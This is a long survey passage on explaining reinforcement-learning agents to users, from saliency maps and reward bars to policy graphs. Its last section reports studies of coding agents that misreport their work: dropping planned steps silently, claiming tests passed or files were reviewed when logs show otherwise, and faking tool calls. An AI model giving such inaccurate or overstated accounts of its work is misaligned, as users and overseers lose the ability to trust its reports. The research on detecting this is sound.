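In this version, $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s'$. For an agent that walks past the obstacle without touching it, the expected penalty is zero on both routes, so the means of 0.67 and 0.17 would both become 0 and the contrast would disappear.

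This matters because closeness may not be the agent's reason. The robot lost points just for being near the stairs, but the agent in the grid world lost reward only for stepping on a dangerous object, and it earned more for reaching the goal sooner. It would have no reason to keep its distance unless it sometimes made wrong moves. If it still acted partly at random during training, a random step beside an obstacle could land on it. If the agent learned its detour this way, the explanation is roughly right. But it might instead take the long route because it had rarely tried the short one, and the predictor could still give 0.67 and 0.17.

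The discount factor raises a similar problem, because the predictors used 0.5 and the agent used 0.99. With 0.99, the two means in the example would be 0.99 and 0.97, which is hardly a contrast. The lower value makes nearby objects stand out but hides distant ones. A reward of 1 ten steps away has an influence of only 0.002, while the agent still values it at 0.91. The predictors could therefore miss a distant goal that had determined the agent's choice.

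### How closely the predictors match the agent

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested faithfulness by trying to reconstruct the agent's actions from the predictors. In the grid world, they added the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones and picked the action with the highest total. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the same influences reached 76%. The predictors therefore contain much of what determined the agent's behaviour, but they give the wrong action in about a quarter of cases.

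Agreement rose to 83% in states with an influence of at least 0.1, and above 90% at higher thresholds. Where the influence of the goal was 0.2 or more, the goal's predictor alone matched the agent every time. Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that the explanations are most faithful when decisions matter most. But with a discount factor of 0.5, an influence of 0.2 means the goal is at most about three steps away, and almost any competent agent that close would head for it. Users are more likely to be surprised by the agent's choice at a fork much earlier in the route.

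The researchers also used *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*, in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools until it can collect a diamond. They used 15 influence predictors, including ones for wood, stone, weapons and health. The sum of their influences matched the agent's action 73% of the time. The classifier was less accurate than in the grid world. It chose correctly among 11 actions 61% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

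Another result from *Crafter* looks far better: over nine runs, the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own values by an average of 3.13%. This figure measures the difference in the total value of each state, not in the choice of action. The *Crafter* predictors also learned differently, by estimating future rewards from the agent's own course of action. If each predictor estimates its share of the same future, the shares should add up to roughly the agent's total. The small error suggests that they did, but it does not show that each share is right, because an overestimate in one predictor can cancel an underestimate in another. It is also weak evidence about the grid-world predictors, which used the maximum.

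### Whether people could predict the agent

In the grid-world study, 81 people recruited online watched an agent that had to reach a green square. They knew that some coloured shapes were dangerous, but not which ones. Before each of three rounds, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down, and afterwards they saw the correct answer. Depending on their group, they also saw an Experiential Explanation, a heatmap of the agent's values across the grid, the average $Q$ for each route, or nothing more.

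The researchers made every participant's first prediction wrong, so everyone started with a mistaken expectation to correct. They waited for each participant's guess, then chose the dangerous shape so that the agent would go the other way. The same shape stayed dangerous in the next two rounds, and only the predictions in those rounds counted. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

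| What participants saw besides the correct answer | Both later predictions correct | Described the explanation as useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 85.7% (18 of 21) | 81.0% |
| Heatmap | 63.2% (12 of 19) | 31.6% |
| Average $Q$ for each route | 66.7% (14 of 21) | 47.6% |
| Nothing more | 55.0% (11 of 20) | not applicable |

Only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The gap between Experiential Explanations and the $Q$-values is only four people, so the study does not establish that either is better for prediction. More than half of the people without an explanation also got both predictions right, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing, so seeing what the agent did was evidently enough for many of them.

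Experiential Explanations had a clearer advantage in the ratings. On a five-point scale, participants gave them 4.38 for understandability, against 3.28 for the $Q$-values and 3.0 for the heatmap. Participants also rated them significantly higher than the heatmap for completeness (3.62 against 2.42) and satisfaction (3.71 against 2.63). Experiential Explanations had the highest average on every quality except trust.

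When participants gave reasons for their predictions, 71% of those with Experiential Explanations used the kind of information they had been given, which was about objects and their dangers. The figures were 21% for the heatmap group and 28% for the $Q$-value group, and both groups relied heavily on what the agent had done before. This supports the view that people can reason with "the blue squares are dangerous" more easily than with numbers like 9.84 and 9.66. But it doesn't show that influence predictors are necessary, because no group received a plain sentence naming the dangerous shape. Alabdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their sentences only with pictures and numbers.

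The *Crafter* study set a harder task. Its 96 participants saw an agent called Jade choose between two options, such as collecting wood from a sparse forest or a dense one. The researchers changed how things looked, showing trees as rocks and zombies as ducks, to stop participants relying on knowledge of *Minecraft*. One group read an explanation that listed Jade's most important influences after each option. For the sparse forest, these might be building a table, making a stone pickaxe and collecting stone. For the dense forest, they might be making a wooden pickaxe, staying healthy and avoiding zombies. A second group saw only the agent's value for each option, and a third saw only which option Jade chose.

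Afterwards, participants predicted what Jade would do at a later decision. Among those who had read about the influences, accuracy rose from 40.6% on their first guess, made before any explanation, to 71.9%. It stayed at 28.1% in the group that saw values and fell from 37.5% to 34.4% in the group without explanations. The advantage of the influence explanations was statistically significant, so this is stronger evidence than the grid-world result.

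However, the test questions were close to what the explanation had already told participants. They had just read what Jade would prioritise next, and the correct answer to the later question depended on which influence was highest. In another task, they ranked the influences at the first decision by importance. The influence group made much smaller errors there too, but it had already seen a list of the most important influences. Participants who saw only that one forest was worth 6.99 and the other 5.59 had no way to work out the order. The study therefore shows that people understood the influences and could apply them one step later. It does not show how well they could predict Jade in an unfamiliar situation.

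The ratings did not follow the grid-world pattern. The only significant difference was in whether the explanations had sufficient detail, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, the influence explanations were rated higher, but the printed averages are higher for the values.

Some participants who predicted well were still dissatisfied. One wrote that the descriptions covered what Jade was doing, "but not necessarily why". Another, who answered every question correctly, did not know what Jade's goal was. Others made up what the descriptions left out, and one decided that the grey ducks were "evil robot ducks". Alabdulkarim and colleagues see users' inventions as promising for games and storytelling, but warn against them in medicine or lending, where a made-up reason could mislead a doctor or a refused applicant.

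### From a prediction to a change

Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe the prediction and ordering tasks as tests of actionability, and the tasks do test whether a user could plan around the agent. But participants had no way to change the agent's behaviour, such as moving an obstacle or blocking a route, although the researchers present blocking the stairs as a main benefit of their method. A direct test would let people remove one object from the grid and run the agent again. Some might remove the right object and still see the agent take the detour, just as a stair gate might fail to change the robot's route.

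An outside user also cannot add the method to an agent she already has. The influence predictors need the agent's training experience, with each reward labelled by source, so the manufacturer has to plan for explanations before selling the agent. Answering a question then requires a simulator accurate enough to follow the route the agent did not take. For a household robot, the simulator would have to include the owner's stairs and furniture. If it left out a closed door, the explanation could describe a route the robot could not have taken.

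Some agents already learn a model that predicts how their environment will change. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and Mansi, 2025) uses this model to generate the alternative route. This removes the need for a separate simulator, but any mistakes in the model carry over into the explanation.

The methods described so far keep the situation fixed and compare two actions. An owner who wants to change the robot's behaviour might be better served by methods that look for a similar situation in which the agent would have done what she expected. PolicyExplainer, a tool presented in *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021), finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the expected action, then shows the conditions under which the agent takes each action.

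In one demonstration by Mishra and colleagues, a robot can carry two boxes but delivers them one at a time. A user asks why it moved east when it could have picked up the second box. By comparing the conditions, he sees that the robot picks up a box only when its hands are empty. He still doesn't know why it learned this, but he knows that waiting for it to collect two boxes is pointless. The conditions come from a decision tree that matches the policy in at least 99% of cases. This was possible because the researchers had access to every possible state, which nobody has for a robot in a real home.

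*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified environments like grid worlds and Atari games. Even there, the state that appears most similar may be impossible to bring about. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) stresses that an explanation is actionable only if both the alternative situation and the alternative action are physically possible.

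Even a physically possible change may be outside the user's control. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a robot that runs memory exercises and ends one after a person answers wrongly. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. The caregiver cannot set the person's frustration to 0.7, but she can suggest a break before the next exercise.

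## Showing what the agent attends to, values and usually does

Users can ask a why-not question only if they expected the agent to do something else. On the day the robot arrives, its owner has no particular route in mind and may just want to see what the robot reacts to and how it tends to behave. The table lists what three methods could show her about the robot.

| Method | Question it answers | What the robot's owner would see |
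|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of the input influenced this choice? | The camera image with the stairs brightly marked |
| Reward decomposition | What kinds of reward and penalty did the agent expect from each action? | For each route, one bar for reaching the room and one for being near the stairs |
| Strategy summary | What does the agent do across many situations? | Short clips of the robot at selected moments |

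Saliency maps and reward decomposition are local explanations, while strategy summaries are global. Most of the evidence about them comes from studies in which people watched an agent play a game and tried to work out its goals.

### Marking the inputs that matter

In a saliency map, brighter parts of the agent's input had more influence on its output. One way to make such a map is to change part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Suppose the robot's action value for the short route is 4. If blanking the stairs out of the camera image raises the value to 7, the stairs get a saliency of 3. If blanking out a rug only raises the value to 4.1, the rug gets 0.1 and hardly shows up.

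Anderson and colleagues made maps this way for their strategy-game agent. They changed whole objects instead of single pixels, for example by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%. Another technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the value of the chosen action and works backwards through the neural network, dividing that value among the units in each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) used a selective version that follows the largest contributions and so highlights fewer areas.

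If the stairs are bright on the map, the owner can tell that they mattered, but not whether the robot avoids them or heads for them. The maps also may not be specific to the action. Huber and colleagues tested theirs by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer after another. The maps changed, so they depended on what the network had learned. But the final layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action, had too little effect on the maps. A map for turning left could therefore look much like a map for turning right, which doesn't help an owner who wants to know why the robot didn't turn left.

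People fill these gaps with their own reasons. Anderson and colleagues introduced the maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to understand, but it invites people to judge the agent by their own ideas of how a person should look around. In pilot tests by Huber and colleagues, some participants thought an agent was good when the highlighting was spread over many areas, because they assumed it was considering more information. In fact, the agent had not yet learned which information was important, so someone who chose between robots this way could pick the worse one.

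Practice may make people slightly better at reading saliency maps. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants watched clips of the arcade game Pacman and judged after each one whether a saliency map belonged to it. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. Even the higher figure is modest for a yes-or-no question, and someone who can match a map to a clip may still not know how to use the map.

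### Splitting an action value by type of reward

The drone example showed an action value divided by time step, with one number for each future moment. Reward decomposition divides it by type of reward instead:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ stands for a type of reward, such as reaching the goal or running into danger, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the total future reward of that type that the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose an agent can go up or down:

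| Action | Goal | Danger | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Down | 10 | −4 | 6 |

The agent goes up because the total for going up is 8 and the total for going down is 6. Going down gains 1 more for the goal but loses 3 more to danger. Someone who sees only the totals might wrongly think that the goal is easier to reach by going up. The separate values also let the user work out that, if everything else stayed the same, the danger on the lower route would have to fall from 4 to less than 2 before the agent went down.

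Users usually see the parts as coloured bars, one set for each action. During training, a separate output of the network (or a separate network) learns each $Q_c$ only from rewards of type $c$, and the agent picks the action whose $Q_c$ values have the highest sum. Unlike influence predictors, the bars show the numbers the agent uses to choose its action, though the manufacturer again has to plan for them in advance.

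Giving an agent separate outputs need not reduce its performance. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues trained one driving agent with separate outputs and another with a single output, and the two earned similar rewards.

A bar helps only if the user understands its label. "Near stairs" is clear, but engineers may divide rewards in ways that suit training, and a robot could have a bar for energy used by its motors or for small bonuses that speed up learning. The bars may also leave out what a user cares about most, such as crashes. The agents that Septon and colleagues trained to drive on a simulated motorway lost 3 points for a crash, but the bars covered only the three positive rewards: changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The researchers suggest asking users which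 types of reward make sense to them and dividing the reward function to match.

### What people learned from maps and bars

Anderson and colleagues compared the two displays in a game they built themselves, because commercial strategy games offer too many possible actions for a controlled study. At each turn, the agent had to choose one quarter of a map to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did. One group saw only this, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

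At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored each description against four basic ideas, worth 25% each, adding a little for further detail and subtracting for errors. Only the group that saw both displays scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.005).

Reward bars probably accounted for much of the benefit. Pooled together, the two groups with bars did significantly better than the two groups without them (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086). Pooling doubles the number of people on each side, which makes smaller differences detectable, but half of the people who saw bars also saw maps.

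The two displays also drew attention to different things. About half of all participants had seen reward bars, but they made up 36 of the 46 who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, for example by throwing itself at a target. Ten of the 15 people who pointed this out had seen the maps, but that is too small a number to be strong evidence.

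Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, found a flaw in the agent's estimates. The bars showed large expected penalties for harming allies even when the action was an attack on an enemy, although the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. The flaw arose because the agent had taken some random actions during training to explore, some of these had hit allies, and its estimates still included the risk of such accidents after exploration had stopped. Users cannot correct these estimates, but they can learn not to treat a large penalty bar as a forecast.

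Better descriptions of the agent did not consistently come with better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly. At three others, the group without explanations did best and the group with both displays did worst. One participant without explanations got one of these right by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both displays tried to weigh everything they had seen. People with both displays were also slowed by more than the sum of the delays from maps alone and bars alone, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

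In other cases one display was not enough. At the tenth decision, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. Everyone who had only reward bars got this wrong, apparently because they did not realise how much the agent's own health mattered. The few people who answered correctly in the group with both displays seemed to have used both. So an owner might usually do best with no explanation, and with bars, maps or both when the robot does something odd. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand for this reason.

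### Choosing which moments to show

Bars and maps explain a decision that somebody has already picked out. An owner who wants to know how the robot generally behaves cannot look at every decision, so a strategy summary has to select a few. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, by Amir and Amir, selects moments at which a wrong action would cost the agent a great deal. It gives each state $s$ an importance score:

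$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the difference in value between the best and worst actions. The table shows the calculation for the household robot at two moments, using invented values.

| Moment | Move forward | Wait | Turn back | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the stairs | −10 | 6 | 8 | 8 − (−10) = 18 |
| In an empty corridor | 8 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8 − 7.6 = 0.4 |

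A wrong move in the corridor loses a few seconds, but one at the stairs could wreck the robot. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in a simulator, keeps the states with the highest importance scores and shows each one as a clip with the steps just before and after it. To avoid filling the summary with near-identical scenes, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever is more important.

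The formula sometimes needs adjusting. Huber and colleagues used a version of Pacman with nine actions, several of which do the same thing in many situations. Because the agents had hardly tried some of these actions, the lowest value could be arbitrary, so the researchers subtracted the second-highest value instead. With this rule, the robot's scores would be 2 at the stairs and 0.2 in the corridor.

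The score can also miss dangers the agent has not learned about, because it relies on the values the agent itself assigns to its actions. A robot that has never learned that stairs are dangerous, for example, would value all three actions at the top of the stairs about equally. The moment would get a low score, and the summary would leave out the scene its owner most needs to see.

Even when the values are right, the selection is deliberately unrepresentative. An owner who watches five clips of the robot turning back from the stairs may conclude that it spends its days there. She will learn little about whether it blocks the hallway every morning, since doing so carries no penalty for the robot. A random selection would give her a fairer picture of its routine. But Huber and colleagues point out that a random summary can miss the important moments. A summary of a self-driving car, for example,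 might show only an empty motorway, and not how the car reacts when somebody steps into the road.

### Picking the better of two agents

Huber and colleagues compared clips of important moments with clips of ordinary ones, with and without saliency maps. They trained three Pacman agents. One learned from the normal score, another earned points only for eating power pills (which let Pacman eat the ghosts for a while), and the third received an extra penalty of 100 when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, saw five short clips of each agent. Some groups saw important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the others saw clips from random points in the game, which were more likely to show common situations.

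In one task, participants made a choice that an outside user might face: they watched clips of two agents and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. They received a small bonus if that agent had the higher average score. In another task, they selected up to three objects as the most important to each agent's strategy, gaining points for relevant objects and losing points for irrelevant ones. The table converts the results of the first task to percentages.

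| Clips | Picked the better agent | Score for choosing objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary moments with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Clips of ordinary moments alone were almost no help in picking the better agent, since guessing would be right half the time. Without saliency maps, clips of important moments were significantly better in both tasks (p = 0.014 for picking the agent and p = 0.008 for the objects). With maps, they were significantly better only for the objects.

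Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either task, though the rise from 54% to 65% came close to significance (p = 0.062). Participants who saw the maps along with important moments also described the agents' strategies somewhat better, mainly because more of them noticed that the agents relied on the area right around Pacman, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting, which was hard to follow because it moved with the video.

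The 19 participants who had studied or researched AI seemed to benefit more from the maps than the other participants did when comparing agents. This could easily be chance, because each group had only four or five of them. Huber and colleagues nevertheless suspect that raw saliency maps are more useful to people who debug agents than to people who use agents.

The researchers decided in advance which objects were relevant, largely from the rewards they had used in training, and they acknowledge that this is a weakness in the answer key. An agent that earns points only for power pills does not necessarily respond to the pills on the screen as a person would. It might have learned a route that happens to pass them. The task therefore measures whether people can recognise what an agent was trained for, which may differ from what drives its moves.

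The researchers could judge participants' choice of agent more objectively, because they had measured how many points each agent scored. In earlier experiments by Amir and Amir, which Huber and colleagues summarise, 88 participants compared Pacman agents trained for different lengths of time. They also chose better after seeing important moments than after seeing ordinary ones.

However, a user comparing two agents has to rely on summaries that the algorithm made separately. One might show an agent escaping from a ghost while the other shows its rival heading for a pill, which makes the agents hard to compare. Amitai and Amir have worked on summaries for choosing between two agents. For a buyer comparing two household robots, the most useful clips would probably show both in the same hallway at a point where they would act differently. She would also have to decide which behaviour she prefers.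 In Pacman the better agent scores more points, but a household may prefer a slower robot that keeps out of the way.

### Putting bars and clips together

Since saliency maps had added little to the clips, Septon and colleagues tried reward bars instead. They ran one study of the motorway agents with 127 participants and another of Pacman agents with 159. The agents earned points for different things. One driving agent, for instance, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants compared two types of reward at a time and said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it had no preference.

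People with reward bars answered significantly more of these questions correctly in both studies. Showing important moments instead of ordinary ones helped only in Pacman, and only when there were no bars. Across all agents, bars with important moments were no better than bars with ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the choice of moment could add little once people could see the bars.

The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close together. For the driving agent with 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars and important moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars and ordinary moments, though the margins of error overlap. In a similar case in Pacman, no group was right more than 31% of the time, slightly below the 33% or so expected from choosing at random among three answers.

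The advantage of the bars is less impressive than it first appears, because participants had to say which type of reward an agent put first, and the bars showed how much of each type it expected. Septon and colleagues accept that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. The match was even closer in Pacman, where the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the same action values that the bars displayed. They could not rely on the rewards alone. An agent trained on the game's usual rewards concentrates on ordinary pills, although each is worth the least, because the maze contains so many of them.

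People with bars saw still images, because a bar chart applies to a single moment, while the others watched video. The study therefore compares stills with bars against video without them. The stills with bars were clearly better for learning an agent's goals. Someone who wants to keep out of a robot's way might need to see it move, and neither study tested that.

### Drawing the policy as a graph

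Viewers of clips have to work out the general rule themselves. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents the rules in a diagram. Each box represents a group of similar situations and has a short description, such as "car moves right". Arrows show which action the agent takes there, where that action leads and how likely that result is.

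To make the diagram, the method records up to 500 steps of the agent's behavior and sorts similar states into groups. More groups make the diagram more accurate but harder to read, so the method looks for a number of groups beyond which adding more improves accuracy only slightly. It then labels each group by combining simple statements that users supplied beforehand, such as "there is a stop sign". It also marks groups where the agent's choice of action matters a lot.

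In the graph for blackjack, one box covers all hands worth up to 16, and there the agent always draws another card. In two other boxes, where the dealer has a strong card, it usually stops but sometimes draws. Because these boxes group different situations together, a user cannot tell from them whether the agent will draw in a particular hand.

Liu and colleagues tested the graphs with 163 people recruited online. They used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must swing back and forth to build up speed. Participants saw one frame and had to find the matching box. After learning which box was correct, they predicted what the agent would do next.

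| What participants saw | Found the right box | Predicted the next action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | not applicable | 3% | not applicable |
| Earlier graph method, boxes without descriptions | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Earlier graph method, boxes with pictures | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Graph with descriptions in words | 78% | 87% | 70% |

(The paper's abstract gives 80% against 10% for the next best method, which does not match these detailed results.)

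Only one of the 33 people without a graph predicted the action correctly, far fewer than guessing would produce. They must have shared a wrong idea of what the car would do, perhaps that it would drive towards the top. Global explanations ought to correct this kind of mistake, and Liu and colleagues show that a readable graph can. They do not show that people understood the car better afterwards. Participants still had the graph in front of them, and once they knew which box was right, they only had to read the arrow leading out of it.

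In a second study, students could use the graph to explore "what if" questions about situations they chose. Afterwards, 21 of 44 were more confident that they understood the Mountain Car agent, and 8 were less confident. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come just from spending time with the car.

### Summaries for a team of agents

A separate graph for each agent is not enough when several work together. Suppose one rescue robot clears rubble, another puts out a fire, and the two then lift a beam together. Each graph would show a robot arriving at the beam, and the user would have to work out that neither can lift it alone. The graphs could even mislead her, because combining each robot's most likely plan does not necessarily give the team's most likely plan.

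In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) combine agents' records of completed tasks in a single diagram. Their method covers teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its own surroundings. It draws one point for each task, notes which agents took part, and adds an arrow from each agent's task to that agent's next one. It then removes arrows that repeat what a longer path already shows.

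For the rescue robots, arrows would run from the rubble to the beam and from the fire to the beam. No arrow would connect the rubble and the fire, because each robot recorded only its own work and nothing shows which came first. An operator can see from the missing arrow that she should not count on either order.

In a study, 20 participants each answered six questions using these summaries and six using separate graphs for each agent. They had to say, for example, which robots were most likely to complete a task, or whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the team summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. For the summaries, they saw a table of who does what and a list of ordering rules derived from the diagram, rather than the diagram itself, so the study supports the content of the summaries more than the drawing.

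The method can also answer questions about when agents do a task, what they do afterwards and why they don't do it under certain conditions. To answer why not, it compares the situation the user describes with recorded runs in which the agents completed the task, and reports what was missing. If the diagram doesn't specify the order of the tasks, the answer uses "may", as in "Task B *may* need to be completed". An operator can then send someone to do task B, but this might make no difference.

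In a second study, 21 people used such answers to predict what a rescue team would do. They were right significantly more often than with answers from a comparison method, for all three types of question. Boggess and colleagues had to adapt that method from one for single agents, because none existed for teams of this kind. The adapted version listed only definite conditions and merged the answers for the individual agents. The result shows that leaving out coordination and uncertainty makes people's predictions less accurate, but a stronger comparison method might narrow the gap.

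Saying what "may" be required doesn't always help either. In the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to one "when" question listed 153 possible conditions and no definite ones, so a warehouse manager would still not know which one to act on. The robots worked so independently that the records showed almost nothing about the order of their tasks. The study participants had a much easier case, with four robots and four tasks.

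## What language-model agents tell their users and whether it is true

A language-model agent can describe itself, whereas the bars, clips and diagrams that explain robots and game-playing agents come from software researchers built for that purpose. Suppose a traveller asks a language-model agent to move her to a later flight. Before starting, it writes a plan to find the booking, look for evening flights and ask before paying. While it works, it may display some of its reasoning, such as a note that the 18:40 flight is full. At the end, it reports that she is on the 20:15 and that the airline waived the fee.

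The model generates all of this text, so the text is *testimony*, an account of the work by the agent that did it. The *record* is the rest of the execution trace, which consists of the logged tool calls and their results. In the traveller's case, the record would contain the command the agent sent to the airline's system and the confirmation or error the system returned.

| | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
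|---|---|---|
| Plan | Which steps the agent proposes, in time for the user to object | Whether it will take them |
| Visible reasoning | Which considerations the agent wrote down | Whether they determined what it did |
| Final report | What the agent claims to have done | Whether it did it |
| Tool call | That the agent sent a particular command | Why it sent the command, and whether the command worked |
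| Tool result | What the other system returned | Whether this is what the user wanted |

A traveller who sees only the chat has only the information in the first three rows. She could not tell a false report that the airline waived the fee from a true one without checking a record outside the chat, such as the airline's confirmation email.

Records can be unreliable too. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's report comes back as a tool result, although it is only that agent's own account. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges its Claude Opus 5 model can pass such claims on to users without verifying them. The paper also cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform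 Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Most of the evidence comparing what agents say with records of what they did comes from coding agents. Developers who use these agents are outside users because they can edit the agent's code changes but not the agent itself. They can also check what the agent tells them more easily than the traveller can.

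### Plans and reports compared with the log

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyses 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, and most sessions also have a final report. A language model extracted the steps from each plan and the claims from each report. The paper compares these steps and claims with the logged actions by sorting all three into six types, such as reading, writing and executing.

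For the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, they measured how far the agent departed from its plan:

$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$P$ is the sequence of planned action types, $|P|$ is its length and $L$ is the sequence in the log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both $P$ and $L$. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but the log shows only reading and editing. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1/3. The average divergence across sessions was 0.357.

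On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of the steps they had stated. The study did not measure how often they told the user about a dropped step, so it is unknown how many they dropped silently. The figure could be too high, because in a hand check about 19% of the extracted steps were not in the agent's text. It could also be too low, because an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another still counts as having followed its plan.

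An agent may drop a planned step because it has learned something that makes the step pointless. Developers were no more likely to rework an agent's code after sessions in which it had strayed further from its plan. The traveller should therefore treat a plan as a weak forecast, but not assume from a departure alone that the work is bad.

The final reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions in the log. This figure is low mostly because the reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, each of which could match only one action. Few users would want to read about every file the agent opened, but the reports gave little idea of how the agent had worked. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored an average of 0.20 out of 1.

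Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the log. For a report $R$, they calculated

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P) - \mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose the agent in the example above reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan but only one matches the log, so the repair score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The median score was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. Scores rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude from this that reports move back towards the plan when an agent abandons it.

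Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If the whole plan appears in the log in order, any claims that fit the plan also fit the log, so the repair score cannot be positive whatever the agent writes. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it appears, although some reports clearly did describe steps that the agent had only planned.

The study could not establish how many claims were false. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and a person who checked 99 of its verdicts agreed with only 55. The model accepted 66 of those claims and the person accepted 36, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported. In one hand-checked case, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had searched the test files without running them. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared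 repository, but the log contained no such command.

### Reports that claim too much

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat. One researcher compared each report with the record, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%. A claim was unfaithful if the record contradicted it or could not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true by luck.

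Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had made real changes and run real tests. Agents seldom invented work entirely. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its code to the wrong repository. Another reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a genuine health check of the previous version.

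Showing users a successful result from the record would not have prevented either mistake, because they also needed to know which repository or version the result referred to. Likewise, the traveller's agent could show her a genuine confirmation code from her old booking. The 339 claims include only problems that a user noticed, so mistakes of this kind may be more common than the sample suggests.

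Smyth and colleagues designed a test to count what an agent had left undone. They asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files and report the scope of their review. An agent received credit for a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Every collection was small enough for the model to process at once.

Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted the gap. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower for everyday requests.

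They had also planted defects in the files, which show what a false claim could cost the user.

| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention the gap | 42% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed it was complete | 58% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 77% |

The agents that admitted a gap did the worst reviews, but their users knew to look further, whereas a false claim of completeness gives users no such warning.

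Admissions of incomplete work or failure may also be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents. The record contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they give users who have only the report a reason to believe "I couldn't finish" more readily than "everything works".

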